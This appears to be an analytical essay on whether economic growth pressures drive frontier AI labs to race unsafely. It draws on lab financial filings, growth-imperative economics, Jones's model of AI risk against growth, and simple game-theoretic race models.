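# Economic growth incentives and the race to build AGI: do they push frontier labs to unsafe speed?

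## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Frontier labs are the handful of companies that train the most capable AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their leaders talk openly of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work, though definitions differ. The labs compete for customers and capital, and to be first. Several of their leaders also say that AI development is moving faster than the work of making it safe.

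Events in early September 2026 show how odd this position is. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on a Thursday. That Sunday, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. He added that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had produced a proof of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Calls like Pachocki's usually ask for pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

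Someone who writes such things and stays at the company may be insincere, or he may think that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to a less careful lab. Or the company may be unable to afford the delay. Many critics favor this last explanation, arguing that a lab has to grow and that this need sets its pace. The idea draws on growth-critical economics, which rejects endless growth of output as a goal and includes degrowth, post-growth and steady-state economics. Some of these economists hold that firms and whole economies face a growth imperative, meaning that they must keep growing to avoid serious harm to themselves, whether or not anyone wants the growth.

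### The chain from growth to risk

Applied to AI, the claim is that growth pressure speeds up development, that faster development leaves less time or money for safety, and that this raises risk. All three steps must hold for the claim to be true, and any of them could fail.

One step in the claim is that pressure to grow leads labs to develop models faster. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. It said, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," because it has to pay for computing power that it has already ordered (quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). But a company can raise revenue by selling its existing models to more people. Growth pressure becomes pressure for more capable models only if customers move to whichever model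 is best, or if the lab believes that they will. Anthropic seems to believe something close to this. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a business plan centered on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. On this reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

Faster development need not reduce safety work, since a lab's safety budget can grow with its revenue. Speed becomes unsafe when a lab develops or releases models faster than it can test, understand and secure them. A lab could do this with only one release a year, or avoid it while releasing a model every month. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), a news report on the prospectus, says the company warned investors that its growing use of AI in its own research may advance capabilities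 faster than it can develop and validate safety measures.

Competition can also encourage labs to invest in some kinds of safety. Customers dislike models that hallucinate (present invented claims as fact), and financial firms are slow to use such models in their core work, so a lab that fixes the fault wins business. Trout (2025) therefore argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that competition should lead labs to spend a good deal on preventing frequent, ordinary failures. He expects them to spend little on preventing rare catastrophes, because doing so brings no reliable advantage over competitors and most of the damage would be an externality, falling on people outside the lab.

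Trout's evidence for this neglect is suggestive at best. He cites press reports of rushed tests, OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to be prioritized more or much more. When the survey question gave examples that included everyday harms such as biased decisions, fewer respondents chose "much more", and Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. He may well be right, but the experts were judging how much safety research there is, and they would have given the same answers if the labs had no rivals and had neglected it out of overconfidence.

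The claim that less safety work leads to higher risk rests mostly on argument, since there is no set of AI catastrophes to count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, treats race dynamics, in which each competitor speeds up because others might get ahead even though all might prefer a slower pace, as a "risk amplifier" that makes every other danger likelier and worse. The chapter separately lists corporate indifference, the readiness to accept a known risk when profits are at stake, which could occur even in a monopoly. A shorter test raises the risk only if a longer one would have found a problem and the lab would have acted on it.

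### Forces that are easy to confuse

At least five forces could make a lab hurry, and public debate tends to conflate them. Rivalry between labs, investors' expectations and governments' growth aims are growth incentives in the ordinary sense. Rivalry between states is about power and security, and a founder's belief that he must be first is a conviction about history. These last two could push labs to hurry even in an economy that did not grow.

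| Force | Why it makes a lab hurry | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between labs | A competitor may take customers or first place | Release dates that move when a rival announces a model |
| Investors' expectations | Backers paid for growth and can withhold the next round of money | Decisions that cluster around fundraising, results or a share listing |
| Governments' growth aims | Ministers want output, jobs and investment | Rules that officials soften or postpone for the sake of growth |
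| Rivalry between states | One country fears another's lead | Official support for speed even where it earns nothing |
| Founders' belief that they must be first | The winner, they think, will shape the future | Haste at a lab with ample money and no close rival |

Investors' expectations come closest to the textbook growth imperative. When Trout wrote in 2025, OpenAI was valued at about 75 times its last annual revenue and Anthropic at about 30 times, prices that make sense only to buyers who expect an enormous market. He argues that a startup that fails to grow as promised can lose its backers and then face closure or a forced sale to owners who will push harder. Company law leaves some room to resist this pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1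 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Such a board may choose safety over revenue, but its legal duty does not determine how often it will.

Rivalry between countries gets much of the attention in Washington. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the same week as Pachocki's essay, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. A US lab's nearest competitor is therefore another US lab. Fear of China is a poor explanation for why a company ships a model this month instead of next month, though it is a better explanation for why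 a government might refuse to make all of its companies wait.

Trout thinks it safest to assume that the founders mean what they say about AGI and believe that whoever wins the race will decide the fate of humanity. A person who believes this would hurry even without shareholders to satisfy. The same belief also appeals to investors, so its effect is hard to separate from that of financial incentives.

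### How a frontier lab earns and spends

A frontier lab has to pay for pretraining, staff and experiments before a model earns any revenue. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, roughly one and a half times its revenue. Costs can fall quickly relative to revenue once customers arrive. Based on figures in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, as half-year revenue rose from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion.

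A lab spends much of its computing budget on models it has not yet released. Kahn puts the cost of serving Anthropic's customers in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion and the cost of computing and infrastructure for research at $9.7 billion. The research figure is higher than the $8.95 billion that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives for all computing and infrastructure, perhaps because Kahn's figure includes other research costs. Serving customers was the smaller part of the spending on either figure.

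Revenue figures also need care, because companies and reporters often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a run rate of about $46 billion. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion.

Labs' largest obligations are compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for chips, servers or data-centre capacity in future years. Labs sign many of them before they know how much customers will use. Kahn counts at least $475 billion of such commitments to cloud providers at Anthropic alone, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. A New York Times tally, reported by The Indian Express, reaches $807 billion, part of it conditional. Anthropic must pay much of this however little its customers use, but about 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, and many of them can cut back or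 leave with little or no notice.

Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026 and had just made a small operating profit, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* (2026). So none of this means that it is about to run out of money. The pressure comes from payments it has promised to make in later years, which it can cover only with continued growth or new capital.

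A lab must also earn its money back while it can still charge a premium for its model, and that period looks short. Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of language models into one capability score and tracks which model scores highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then until June 2026, 17 models held the top place, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest lead in that period, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

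The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* overstates the rivalry by describing this as the lead changing hands 17 times. Epoch counts every new top model, even when it comes from the lab that already led. Its release dates imply that three of the six longest leads ended that way: o1 displaced OpenAI's own o1-mini, GPT-5 displaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro displaced GPT-5. In the last case the gap was about half a point, well within the margin of error. Epoch says that several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes. The seven-week median therefore measures the time until any better model appears. The time until a competitor takes the lead is longer, but how much longer can't be read from the median. Free alternatives also shorten a model's commercial life. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have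 lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI.

Much larger companies with their own growth targets stand behind the labs. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta plan to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to an independent analyst's tally, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January their plans had totaled about $640 billion. Amazon's share is $220 billion. *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (The Business Times, 2026) rounds the total up to $750 billion. The total is roughly three times what the four spent two years earlier, and most of it goes to AI, according to *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (International Business Times, 2026), which cites the New York Times. Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with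 it.

Yet shareholders do not always push for more. On 29 October 2026 the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after announcing their results, and Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes the sell-off to worries about AI, including the scale of the spending and slower growth in Google's search revenue as users turn to its AI answers. Three of the four had negative cash flow for the quarter. Pressure from investors can therefore slow the building of data centres, but it may not improve safety, because a company short of cash can cut safety research as easily as anything else.

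### Four questions for each case

Plenty of episodes fit the claim that growth incentives cause unsafe speed. Fewer support it. Four questions help to tell the difference.

1. What pressure was there? A general wish to make money is too vague. A funding condition, a payment date, a revenue target or a rival's launch is something that other people can check.
2. What decision followed? The pressure has to come before an identifiable choice, such as bringing a release forward or starting a training run.
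3. Did the safety margin shrink? The margin includes the days available for testing, the people and computing power assigned to safety research, and the power to stop a release. It also includes the terms of the lab's frontier safety policy, its published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.
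4. What else could explain it? Better testing tools shorten tests without making them worse, and a founder's convictions or fear of China may produce the same decision as a revenue target.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer because correlation is unusually weak evidence here. Revenue, investment and capability have all climbed steeply since 2023, and any quantities that rise over the same period will correlate. Rapid development may also be the cause of growth rather than its result. Anthropic's revenue, for example, grew fourteenfold in a year, presumably in part because its models got better. There are also too few frontier labs for a researcher to match fast-growing labs with slow-growing ones that are otherwise alike, and one unusual chief executive can skew the comparison.

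The records that would settle many disputes are private. Outsiders rarely see the original release schedule, the safety team's objections or the board's discussion. Leaks tend to come from people who left unhappy, and launches that went ahead after calm, sufficient testing rarely get reported.

Public statements are plentiful, but the people who make them have interests. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, wrote in an X post reported by Axios that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for compulsory outside audits.

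A prospectus is not a neutral record either. Lawyers have reason to list every conceivable risk, but the company is also trying to sell shares. Mowshowitz, who closely read the parts of Anthropic's prospectus that he thought relevant, thinks the company played the dangers down. The critics have interests of their own. Trout argues for compulsory insurance and works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although it did not fund his article.

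Better evidence comes from decisions that changed soon after the pressure did, while other conditions stayed the same, and from documents written before anyone disputed the decision. Experiments can vary the pressure directly, but they study something much simpler than a lab. Cases in which a lab slowed down under heavy pressure matter just as much. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand for Claude was still growing, and an account of growth incentives has to explain that decision as well as the hurried ones.

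## The growth-critical economists' argument and the replies to it

The idea that growth is a necessity for companies and economies, and not only a goal, is much older than AI. Jackson and Victor (2015), in *Credit creation and the ‘growth imperative’*, trace it to Karl Marx and Rosa Luxemburg. Few mainstream economists accept it. According to an overview on the website of EPFL, a Swiss university, current growth theorists either ignore a growth imperative or deny it, as Robert Solow did.

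Writers who take the idea seriously disagree about what forces growth. In the peer-reviewed economics article *Growth imperatives*, Richters and Siemoneit (2019) sort the debate by how strong the coercion is, on a scale that starts at free will, and who feels it. They look separately at firms, households and nation states. That separation matters a good deal for AI, because a government that fears unemployment may need a growing economy without any particular lab being obliged to train a bigger model. Competition could also force a lab to grow even if the economy as a whole were not growing.

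### Competition and the need to invest

If two firms make the same product and one buys a machine that cuts its costs, that firm can undercut the other, which then has to buy the machine too or lose its customers. Once both own the machine, neither has an advantage, and a better machine is already on sale. Each firm therefore has to keep making net investments, meaning investments beyond replacing worn-out equipment. This is the mechanism that Richters and Siemoneit accept after scrutiny. An earlier version of their article, *The contested concept of growth imperatives*, identifies technological innovation as "a systematic necessity to net invest".

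This mechanism forces a firm only to keep up, which it can do without growing. A bakery can replace its oven with a more efficient one and keep selling the same number of loaves. It has to grow only if each round of investment costs more than the last, because level sales then can't pay for the next round.

Frontier labs fit that description unusually well. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the computing power used to train a frontier model doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. The number of transistors on a chip doubles only about every two years, so better chips alone could not have kept training costs from rising. The lead a lab gains from this spending is also usually short.

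The compulsion applies only to labs that want to stay at the frontier. A lab could instead stop training frontier models and stay in business by selling older ones cheaply. How viable this is depends on how much older models can still earn, which free open-weight models must reduce. Leaving the frontier would be even harder for a lab that has already ordered computing power for the next several years.

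### Credit and the expectation of profit

The best-known version of the growth imperative concerns money. Commercial banks create money when they lend, and borrowers must repay the loans with interest. Richard Douthwaite, whom Jackson and Victor quote, concluded that "the economy must grow continuously if it is not to collapse."

The problem with this argument is that the interest a borrower pays can return to it as revenue. For example, a firm might owe its bank $5 of interest a year. If the bank pays that $5 to its shareholders and they spend it on the firm's products, the firm has the money to pay again next year. This can continue indefinitely without economic growth.

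Matthias Binswanger, in a 2009 paper that Jackson and Victor call a landmark, argued that some of the dollars might stay in banks instead of returning to firms. Banks need capital in case loans go bad, so they hold back part of their profits. If the bank in the example keeps $2 of its $5, firms as a group receive $2 less than they need, and new lending has to fill the gap every year. Binswanger concluded that "a zero growth rate is not feasible in the long run." He accepted that the minimum growth rate could fall to zero if banks distributed all their profits to households, but he ruled that case out because banks need to retain capital. He also said he had not set out to describe a whole modern capitalist economy.

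Jackson and Victor tried to model an economy that has interest-bearing debt but doesn't grow. Their computer model contains households, firms, banks, a government and a central bank, and every payment by one is income for another. GDP starts at $2 trillion. Firms owe $3 trillion at 5% interest and invest $400 billion a year, exactly enough to replace the equipment that wears out. Banks must hold safe assets worth at least 8% of their loans. Output stayed flat for the whole run at every loan rate they tried between 0% and 15%.

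Jackson and Victor then tested how the model responded to shocks. When consumer spending varied at random by up to 2.5%, growth fluctuated around zero. A one-off 5% fall in spending set off swings that died away. The swings kept widening if firms reacted more strongly to changes in demand, and the economy collapsed if the government insisted on balancing its budget straight after the fall. Extra public spending in bad times steadied it. They also started the model at 2% growth and had the government slow its own spending over ten years, and the economy stopped growing without a crash.

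Jackson and Victor disagree with Binswanger because they treat the banks' cushion differently. In their model the cushion is a fixed share of lending, so when lending stops growing, the bank has nothing more to set aside and can pay out all its profit. Binswanger's conclusion holds only if banks keep adding to the cushion when their lending isn't growing, and it is hard to see why they would.

Jackson and Victor's result is more credible because they favor monetary reform and might have welcomed the opposite finding. The journal version, *Does credit create a 'growth imperative'?*, was also peer reviewed. But the result is narrow, because they chose starting values for investment, taxes and household spending so that nothing would push output upward, and they left out prices, housing and population change. It suggests that interest does not compel an economy to grow, but it does not show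 whether people in a capitalist economy would ever choose to end growth. Jackson and Victor themselves list the pursuit of profit, speculation and people's wish for higher incomes as remaining incentives to grow.

The result also doesn't free individual companies from the need to grow. An economy can have zero growth while firms in it go bankrupt for missing their payments. A frontier lab that has sold shares at a very high price, or ordered years of computing power in advance, has to grow because of its own commitments, not because of the banking system. On Richters and Siemoneit's scale, such a lab starts near free will, when it decides how much to promise, and moves toward coercion as the payment dates approach. Anthropic's statement to investors that it "must" expand revenue rapidly describes the later stage.

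### Labor-saving technology

When firms raise the output of each worker, the economy needs fewer workers to make the same amount. Jackson and Victor call the result a "productivity trap", in which only continued growth can hold unemployment down. Their model economy employs about 20 million people. If output per worker rose by 2% a year and total output stayed the same, about 16.4 million jobs would remain after ten years. Growth critics commonly propose sharing the work through shorter hours, but a government that cannot arrange this will want growth.

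*The Structure Agency Relation of Growth Imperative Hypotheses in a Credit Economy* derives a growth imperative from the same fear. It starts from stagnation, defined as growth too slow to create full employment. People's saving habits and choices about which assets to hold keep the interest rate above the level that full employment would need. So at least one theoretical result supports a growth imperative in a credit economy, through the political pressure that unemployment puts on governments.

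AI could make this mechanism much stronger, since replacing labor is a large part of what the labs hope to sell. The mechanism would still affect labs only indirectly, for instance through ministers who weaken safety rules to promote growth. It does not explain why a lab would release a model before finishing its tests.

### What growth critics have written about AI

The paper by O'Neill and colleagues, most of them economists in Barcelona, applies these ideas to AI most fully. They argue that alignment, which computer scientists usually treat as a technical problem, is also an economic one, because an economy whose goal is endless growth is itself misaligned with human wellbeing. They write that companies such as Google and OpenAI are in an arms race driven by growth in profits, data extraction and market dominance. They think the same technology would be much safer in an economy that aimed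 to provide enough for everyone.

O'Neill and colleagues combine two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that competition and the profit motive make companies hurry. The second is that in a growth economy "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal," and that a superintelligent system might then treat people as raw material. The second claim does not follow, because a company that wants to grow can sell a product that has no such aim. Commercial pressure can shape what a model does, for example by rewarding whatever keeps users coming back, but that is a narrower worry and has little to do with GDP.

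The paper offers argument but little evidence for its claim about companies. It estimates how long twelve measures of AI and related technology have taken to double, from about three months for one to about three years for another. It also sketches five paths for world income per person up to 2050 and compares job satisfaction with exposure to automation in 417 occupations. None of this compares labs under heavy growth pressure with labs under less. Devdiscourse's *Capitalist incentives could push AI toward catastrophic outcomes* (2026), the press report that brought the study some attention in February, called it a "major research paper", but it is a preprint that argues for a position.

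O'Neill and colleagues do not want to stop AI. They would replace optimizing, which means maximizing one thing, with satisficing, which means meeting several separate needs well enough without maximizing any of them. They would cap the energy or computing power AI may use and favor tools that people control over systems that act on their own. They also propose turning the core labs into not-for-profit bodies under collective ownership, or moving the work to an international institution modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. These last proposals are the most relevant to speed, on the assumption that a lab without shareholders would hurry less.

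Rollo makes the case more bluntly in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, an advocacy essay. He works for CASSE, an organization that campaigns for a steady-state economy, and sits on the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, which he says was the first city to pass a resolution for a moratorium on AGI. He blames the pursuit of "trillions of dollars in returns" for a reckless culture in the technology industry and calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania". His most specific argument is that a system able to do any human job, around the clock, would be worth so much that companies accept dangers they could avoid by building narrower tools.

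But Rollo names a geopolitical arms race as a second explanation for the spending. He does not say how much of the haste each explanation accounts for, and the case against growth depends on that.

O'Neill and colleagues know of only two earlier studies that connect post-growth thinking with AI. Pueyo warned in 2018 of superintelligent AI emerging under a neoliberal regime, and Meyers in 2024 judged one type of machine learning by whether it enlarges its users' autonomy. The best-known growth critics, Tim Jackson, Jason Hickel, Giorgos Kallis and Kate Raworth, seem to have written little about AI companies in the academic literature, though Kallis commented on O'Neill and colleagues' draft, and their paper uses Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram of the space between human needs and environmental limits. Growth-critical economics therefore doesn't establish whether growth pressure makes labs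 unsafe, but it does offer a set of mechanisms with consequences that researchers could check.

### Three predictions

If profit expectations constrain a frontier lab, investors should penalize it for slowing down. After the lab announces a delay for safety reasons, its share price or private valuation should fall relative to its competitors', or new funding should arrive later and on worse terms. A successful funding round soon after a long delay would be evidence against this prediction. A fall in the lab's price would be ambiguous evidence for it, because investors may take the delay as a sign that the model does not work.

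If competition drives labs' speed, leaders who want to slow down will not do so alone. They will probably call for rules that cover every lab, or promise to stop if others stop, and keep building in the meantime. A lab gives up very little by pausing for a week or two, so a short pause is not evidence for or against this explanation. A lab that gave up its lead or a large amount of revenue, when no competitor had agreed to do the same, would be evidence against it.

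Nonprofit control, caps on investors' returns and boards with a public purpose are protections that all disadvantage investors. If the growth critics are right, these protections should weaken when a lab needs money, and the changes should cluster around funding rounds. A board that turned down money to keep its powers would be strong evidence against the critics. A structure that survived several rounds intact would be weaker evidence, because it might have survived only because nobody had tested it.

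Some of these predictions would be better evidence for the argument than others. Those about investors' reactions and company forms concern money, so if they come true, growth incentives are a natural explanation. But almost any theory of rivalry would predict that labs are reluctant to slow down alone, including theories in which nobody cares about profit.

### Rivalry without a growth economy

The most damaging reply to the growth critics is probably that a race for power or prestige can happen without investors, revenue targets or a growing economy. The United States had no shareholders to satisfy when it built the first atomic bombs, but it built them at great speed because its government feared that Germany would get there first. A commenter argued in the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that fear of conquest or competitive disadvantage can drive spending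 on dangerous technology however much a society already consumes.

It also weakens the remedy, because the publicly owned lab that O'Neill and colleagues propose would remove the investors but might still face a rival state. They support public ownership by quoting Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who thought it insane to let a startup develop superintelligence and compared it to leaving the atomic bomb to Uber. A government that took over the work for that reason would very likely still be racing. A single international institution would deal with the problem better, provided the main powers joined it.

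The growth critics can fairly reply that a founder driven by rivalry still needs money. Being first requires computing power worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and at present most of the money comes from investors and companies that expect a return. The growth economy may therefore fund the race even where it does not motivate the founders. If investors lost interest, a founder with the same convictions would have to slow down unless a government stepped in.

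### Whether a richer society buys more safety

Another reply is that slower growth would not make people safer, even though growth has brought dangerous technology. Trammell, an economist, and Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee mentioned earlier, make this argument formally in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), a working paper about risks that threaten human extinction or a comparable loss. They give two reasons why faster growth might lower the total risk over all time even if it raises the risk per year for a while.

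One is that a society which moves faster spends less time at each dangerous stage. The other is that a richer society should be willing to give up more for safety, because someone who already consumes a great deal gains little from consuming more but has a lot to lose by dying. Risk would then rise with development at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve after a similar one that Simon Kuznets proposed for inequality.

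*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the formula behind this, in its own notation:

m = m̃ × C^ε × x^β

Here m is the risk of catastrophe at a given moment, m̃ is a constant, C is consumption, x is the share of output that people consume, and 1 − x is the share they give up for safety. The exponents ε and β determine how strongly risk responds to consumption and to safety spending, respectively. If ε is 1 and β is 2, doubling C alone doubles the risk. To return the risk to its earlier level, x must fall to about 71% of its earlier value, so a society that had spent nothing on safety would have to devote about 29% of its output to it. That is a very large share, but people would still consume twice as much as before.

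Whether speed helps depends on where the danger comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner separate state risk, which comes from living with dangerous technology that already exists, from transition risk, which comes from the experiments that create new technology. Suppose a society must run ten risky experiments before it reaches safety. It runs one a year, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, and existing technology adds another 1% a year. Ignoring compounding, the total risk is 20%, half from the experiments and half from existing technology. At two experiments a year, the experiments take five years, so existing technology adds only 5%. If each experiment is as safe as before, the total falls to 15%. But if haste doubles the danger of each experiment, they add 20% and the total rises to 25%.

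Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they write that faster growth raises transition risk if the danger is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", meaning that twice the pace brings more than twice the danger. Even then, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. In their December 2025 version, they add that this rate "may easily be high".

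This is a good argument against halting all economic growth, but a much weaker defense of a frontier lab's speed. The 2024 paper is about acceleration across all sectors, whereas the race to AGI speeds up one risky technology without necessarily speeding up the defenses against it. The argument also assumes that policy is good enough to turn the extra wealth into safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make exceptions to their result for extreme policy failure and for cases where speed directly adds to risk. Critics of the labs say the industry is such an exception, because each lab leaves too little time for safety and no one makes them all spend more time on it.

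### How much risk growth could justify

A last reply grants that AI is dangerous and asks whether the prize is worth it. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, an article in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a peer-reviewed journal, works out how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth. He imagines a planner who acts for everyone and can switch the AI off. Each year that the AI runs, consumption per person grows by g, and there is a chance δ that everyone dies. The planner should keep going as long as

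δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the notation of economics, v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c). The top line is the benefit of being alive with consumption c, and the bottom line converts that benefit into consumption by using the worth of one extra dollar, u′(c).

In the 2023 working paper, Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, which makes v roughly 6. He assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, against 2% historically. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, running the AI for another year loses the equivalent of 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and gains 10%, so the planner keeps running it. But as people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, and the planner stops when v reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, the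 loss is already 12% and the AI should never run.

How soon v rises from 6 to 10 depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. At γ = 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so to gain 4, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth a year, that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long at a 1% annual risk is about 67%. At γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57, which takes only four and a half years.

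| γ | Worth of an extra dollar once consumption has doubled | Years the AI should run | Gain in consumption | Chance of extinction the planner accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | A quarter | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | An eighth | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

All these results assume the 1% yearly risk. Jones says that his risk figures are "completely made up" and uses them to show how the decision works. The decision is unstable under small changes to the assumptions. Doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% reduces the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to zero. Reasonable economists disagree about whether γ should be 1 or 2, and moving from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk from one in three to one in twenty-five.

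A second model replaces the made-up yearly risk with a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or delivers its benefits. Jones calculates the highest risk the planner should take. He also considers an extreme case in which consumption becomes infinite overnight, and another in which AI halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
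|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk, because the benefit anyone can get from consumption has an upper limit. But longer lives do not lose their value as people get richer, and they are measured in the same units as extinction, years of life. The best argument for taking a risk with AI is therefore medical, and higher GDP adds little to it once γ is 2 or more.

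Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With very little discounting and γ = 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, since there is more future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives. Many readers will take the 91% figure as a reason to distrust the model. Jones notes that it treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equally bad as a 10% chance that everybody dies, although many people feel that extinction is worse.

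He also leaves out the possibility that safety research may lower the risk, in which case it could be best to wait until further work stops helping. A planner who accepts a 4% risk today might still do better to wait if two more years of testing would bring it down to 1%. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post for effective altruists, adds the option of a pause. Its author corrected the code in August 2025 after finding an error in the search for the best policy, and in the new version a pause is the best policy in some cases. Jones took up the related question of spending in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025).

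Jones's model implies that, at any γ of 1 or above, wealthy founders and investors should be more cautious than almost anyone, because the richer someone is, the less an extra dollar is worth to them and the more they stand to lose by dying. If they hurry anyway, either they think the risk is very small, or they want something that isn't in the model, such as being first, or they think that holding back would not reduce the risk, since a lab can switch off only its own AI and the planner in Jones's model can switch off all the AI in the world.

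## Economic models of a race between labs

Unlike Jones's planner, a lab has rivals it can't control. Economists study such situations with game theory, in which each player chooses its best response to what the others do. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium when no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Such a model can show whether a given set of motives would be enough to produce a dangerous race, and which of those motives matter most, but it can't show what labs actually do.

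### A race small enough to solve by hand

To illustrate the basic mechanism, suppose each of n labs divides one unit of resources between speed, x, and safety, 1 − x. A lab's chance of winning is its share of all the resources put into speed, so a lab that puts in twice as much as its only rival wins two times out of three. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability equal to the winner's x. A safe win is worth 1 to the lab, and every other outcome is worth 0.

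Suppose one lab chooses speed y while each of its n − 1 rivals chooses x. Its expected payoff is its chance of winning times the chance that its AI is safe:

y / (y + (n − 1)x) × (1 − y)

A higher y makes the lab likelier to win and makes the win likelier to be worthless. The best y is the point where these effects cancel out, which is where the derivative is zero:

(1 − 2y) × (y + (n − 1)x) = y × (1 − y)

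All the labs are alike, so in equilibrium y equals x. Substituting x for y and dividing by x gives n(1 − 2x) = 1 − x, and therefore

x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)

Because some lab always wins, x is also the risk of disaster. That risk is 0 with one lab, since a lab without rivals wins however slowly it goes. It rises to 33% with two labs and 44% with five, and approaches 50% as more labs join.

Two labs would both gain from an agreement to slow down. At a speed of 33%, each can expect a half times two thirds, or 0.33. If both slow to 10%, each can expect 0.45. But if one lab then raised its speed to 23% while the other stayed at 10%, it would win about 70% of the time and could expect 0.54, so the agreement would fail unless someone enforced it.

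This result rests on strong assumptions. A lab that loses gets 0 whether or not the winner's AI is safe, so labs gain only by winning and have no reason to care about a disaster that a rival causes. A lab can speed up only by reducing safety. The example doesn't include investors or revenue targets, and the prize could be power or a place in history instead of money.

### Enmity and knowledge of rivals

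*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a richer version in which teams differ in capability. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins, and the winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds a rival's safe win. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

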